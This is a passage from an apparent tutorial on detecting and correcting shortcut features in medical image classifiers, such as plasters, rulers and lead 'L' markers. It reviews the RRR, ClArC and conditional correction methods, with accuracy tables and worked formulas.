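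2. **Label and locate.** Use the reference examples or the cluster to label images that contain the shortcut. Train a linear classifier on one layer's activations to separate them from other images, which gives a direction for the shortcut. Then run a backward pass from this direction to mark the shortcut in each image.
3. **Revise.** Retrain or adjust the network so that it relies less on the marked feature.
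4. **Evaluate.** Cut the shortcut out of some images, paste it onto others, and measure accuracy again.

The map in the second step starts with $R = a \circ h$, the activations $a$ multiplied entry by entry by the direction $h$. This is like a CRP map that starts from a channel's own activations, except that it uses a direction instead of a channel.

Pahde and colleagues applied the procedure to skin lesions from ISIC 2019 and to X-rays of children's hands, from which the networks estimated age. Radiologists put a small lead "L" on the X-ray plate to mark the side of the body. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger in X-rays of younger children, and the networks used its size as a shortcut to predict age. CRP revealed this shortcut, but SpRAy produced no cluster for it. This is probably the best example of CRP finding something that another automated method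 missed, although it is only one case.

For the third step, they compared several methods. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds a penalty during training if the output is sensitive to the pixels of the shortcut. In the version used here, with gradient $\nabla f$ and a mask *M* that is 1 on the shortcut, the penalty is

$$\frac{|\nabla f| \cdot M}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert\, \lVert M \rVert}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, one on the lesion and one on a plaster, and the size of the gradient is 3 on the lesion and 4 on the plaster. The penalty is 4/5, or 0.8. It would be 0 if the output no longer responded to the plaster. CDEP is similar but measures importance on the forward pass instead of with gradients.

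The other two methods, from a framework called ClArC, work on the direction inside the network. During retraining, a-ClArC adds the direction to the activations of all images, so that it no longer helps predict the label. The other, p-ClArC, suppresses the direction whenever the network makes a prediction.

### Accuracy before and after

Pahde and colleagues tested each method on real shortcuts and on text they had inserted into some training images of one class. They retrained only the last fully connected layers for ten epochs, and did the same without a correction for comparison. The table gives the percentage accuracy without and with RRR, the method they found most consistent. "Biased" images are test images with the shortcut pasted on.

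| Shortcut and test images | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasters, biased | 71.5 → 74.4 | 76.8 → 77.1 | 80.1 → 80.1 |
| Plasters, original | 80.1 → 78.0 | 83.3 → 83.4 | 85.4 → 84.6 |
| Text on skin, biased | 19.1 → 32.4 | 35.6 → 75.7 | 30.2 → 65.9 |
| Text on skin, original | 86.9 → 85.4 | 89.5 → 84.8 | 90.8 → 89.8 |
| "L" marker, biased | 62.2 → 65.7 | 66.6 → 68.9 | 73.6 → 74.3 |
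| "L" marker, original | 78.6 → 78.5 | 75.9 → 75.6 | 78.1 → 78.0 |
| Text on X-rays, biased | 13.6 → 58.5 | 64.9 → 68.0 | 60.3 → 65.5 |
| Text on X-rays, original | 80.3 → 80.7 | 79.2 → 78.5 | 81.4 → 81.6 |

The largest gains are for the artificial text. For plasters and "L" markers, the gain on biased images is at most 3.5 percentage points. A pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion, so even a perfectly corrected network might do worse on biased images than on the originals. Still, the results are stronger evidence that RRR can repair a severe shortcut the researchers created than that it can repair the milder ones they found. With about 2,500 skin images in the test set, the 0.3-point gain for ResNet-18 could easily be chance.

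The original images come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut can help on them, and a network that stops using it may lose some accuracy. A drop in accuracy on these images therefore isn't always a sign of damage.

Text on skin was too strong a clue for RRR to overcome in VGG-16, and the other methods did even worse. Pahde and colleagues think the last layers can't learn an alternative strategy when the signal from the layers below is this strong. RRR may also have failed because its penalty here covers only the predicted class, a possibility suggested by Hesse and colleagues' experiment with colourful patches.

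The VGG-16 results also show why relevance is a poor measure of success. RRR cut the share of relevance on the text from 76.3% to 12.0%, but the network still misclassified two thirds of the biased images. RRR directly penalizes sensitivity to the marked pixels, so lower relevance there is close to its training objective. In EfficientNet-B0, a-ClArC raised accuracy on biased images from 30.2% to 79.4%, while the share of relevance on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%, so judging by attribution maps would favor the failed RRR correction over this one.

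In another test, the researchers corrected the VGG-16 skin network for three shortcuts in turn: pen marks from dermatologists, plasters and rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network would not relearn the old shortcuts. After three rounds, accuracy on biased images rose from 71.8% to 72.4% for pen marks, from 71.5% to 74.5% for plasters, and from 68.7% to 71.8% for rulers. Accuracy on the original images barely changed, from 80.1% to 79.9%. No new shortcut emerged, though Pahde and colleagues warn that one might if someone retrained more of the network.

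### Correcting only when necessary

Suppressing a direction for every image can do a lot of harm. When Pahde and colleagues used p-ClArC on VGG-16 to suppress the direction for text on X-rays, accuracy on biased images rose from 13.6% to 25.0%, but accuracy on the original images fell from 80.3% to 58.8%.

The formula helps to explain the damage. If *v* is the direction of the shortcut, with length 1, and $\bar{z}$ is the average activation vector for images without the shortcut, p-ClArC replaces the activations *a* with

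$$a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - \bar{z})\big)$$

With *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *a* = (3, 4) and $\bar{z}$ = (1, 1), the difference $a - \bar{z}$ is (2, 3), which has a component of 3.6 along *v*. Subtracting 3.6*v* from *a* gives (0.84, 1.12). This lowers the component along the shortcut direction *v* from 5 to 1.4, the average for clean images. But the method gives every image this same value, including images in which a higher or lower value reflected something useful. It does no harm only if all other concepts lie at right angles to *v*.

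In practice, the directions overlap. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognizes horses by the hurdles they jump over. The direction for hurdles is related to the one for stripes, so suppressing it could make the network worse at telling horses from zebras. Channel 361 has the same problem with watermarks and whiskers.

Their answer is to correct a prediction only when a condition holds. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. If the condition is met, it recalculates from the chosen layer upwards with the shortcut suppressed. The condition can be that the network predicted a class affected by the shortcut, that a detector found the shortcut in the image, or that the shortcut had high relevance. An expert can also decide whether to apply the correction. With a class condition, a user could suppress watermarks when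 the network predicts "safe" or "whistle" and leave "puma" predictions unchanged.

Bareeva and colleagues tested conditional correction on images of skin lesions and computer-generated birds, and report that it reduced the damage while keeping reliance on the shortcuts low. But it can't fully make up for an inaccurate direction. They added bright reflections to skin images and compared the actual change in a ResNet18's activations with the direction estimated from ordinary dataset images. The better of two estimation methods gave a cosine similarity of 0.469, or an angle of about 62 degrees. Estimating the direction from pairs of images that differed only in the reflection raised the similarity to 0.617. Such pairs are easy to make for reflections but much harder to make for variations in skin tone.

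### Finding the affected images

All these corrections need labelled examples of the shortcut, and a few reference images may not be enough. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) therefore use the direction to search for more examples. They score every image by $h \cdot a$, show the highest-scoring ones to a person, correct the labels, and fit the direction again. This way, they found images with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed.

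Directions were generally better for this search than the single best channel, even though the researchers had chosen that channel using labelled validation data. A user who finds a suspicious channel with CRP may therefore do better to fit a direction to its reference examples than to rely on the channel alone. The choice of layer also matters. For pacemakers, layers near the output worked and early layers failed. The best layer for finding affected images was sometimes not the best for marking the shortcut within them.

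The study also shows which shortcuts people can miss when they inspect channels. It covered skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, with both real and inserted shortcuts. In the skin network, the ruler channels stood out as a group that the network used differently from the rest. But when the researchers brightened the X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, the change was hard to see in any channel's examples. SpRAy revealed it easily, and so did PCX, which groups predictions by their channel relevances. PCX also helped with static noise in the electrocardiograms, which was so common in its class that it didn't look unusual.

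The researchers found every shortcut they considered, with one method or another. But they knew beforehand which ones were there, so their success rate is weak evidence of how many an auditor without that knowledge would find. An unusual group of channels or images can also reflect a medically valid sign that the network rarely uses, rather than a shortcut, and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* leaves it to experts in the field to decide which it is.
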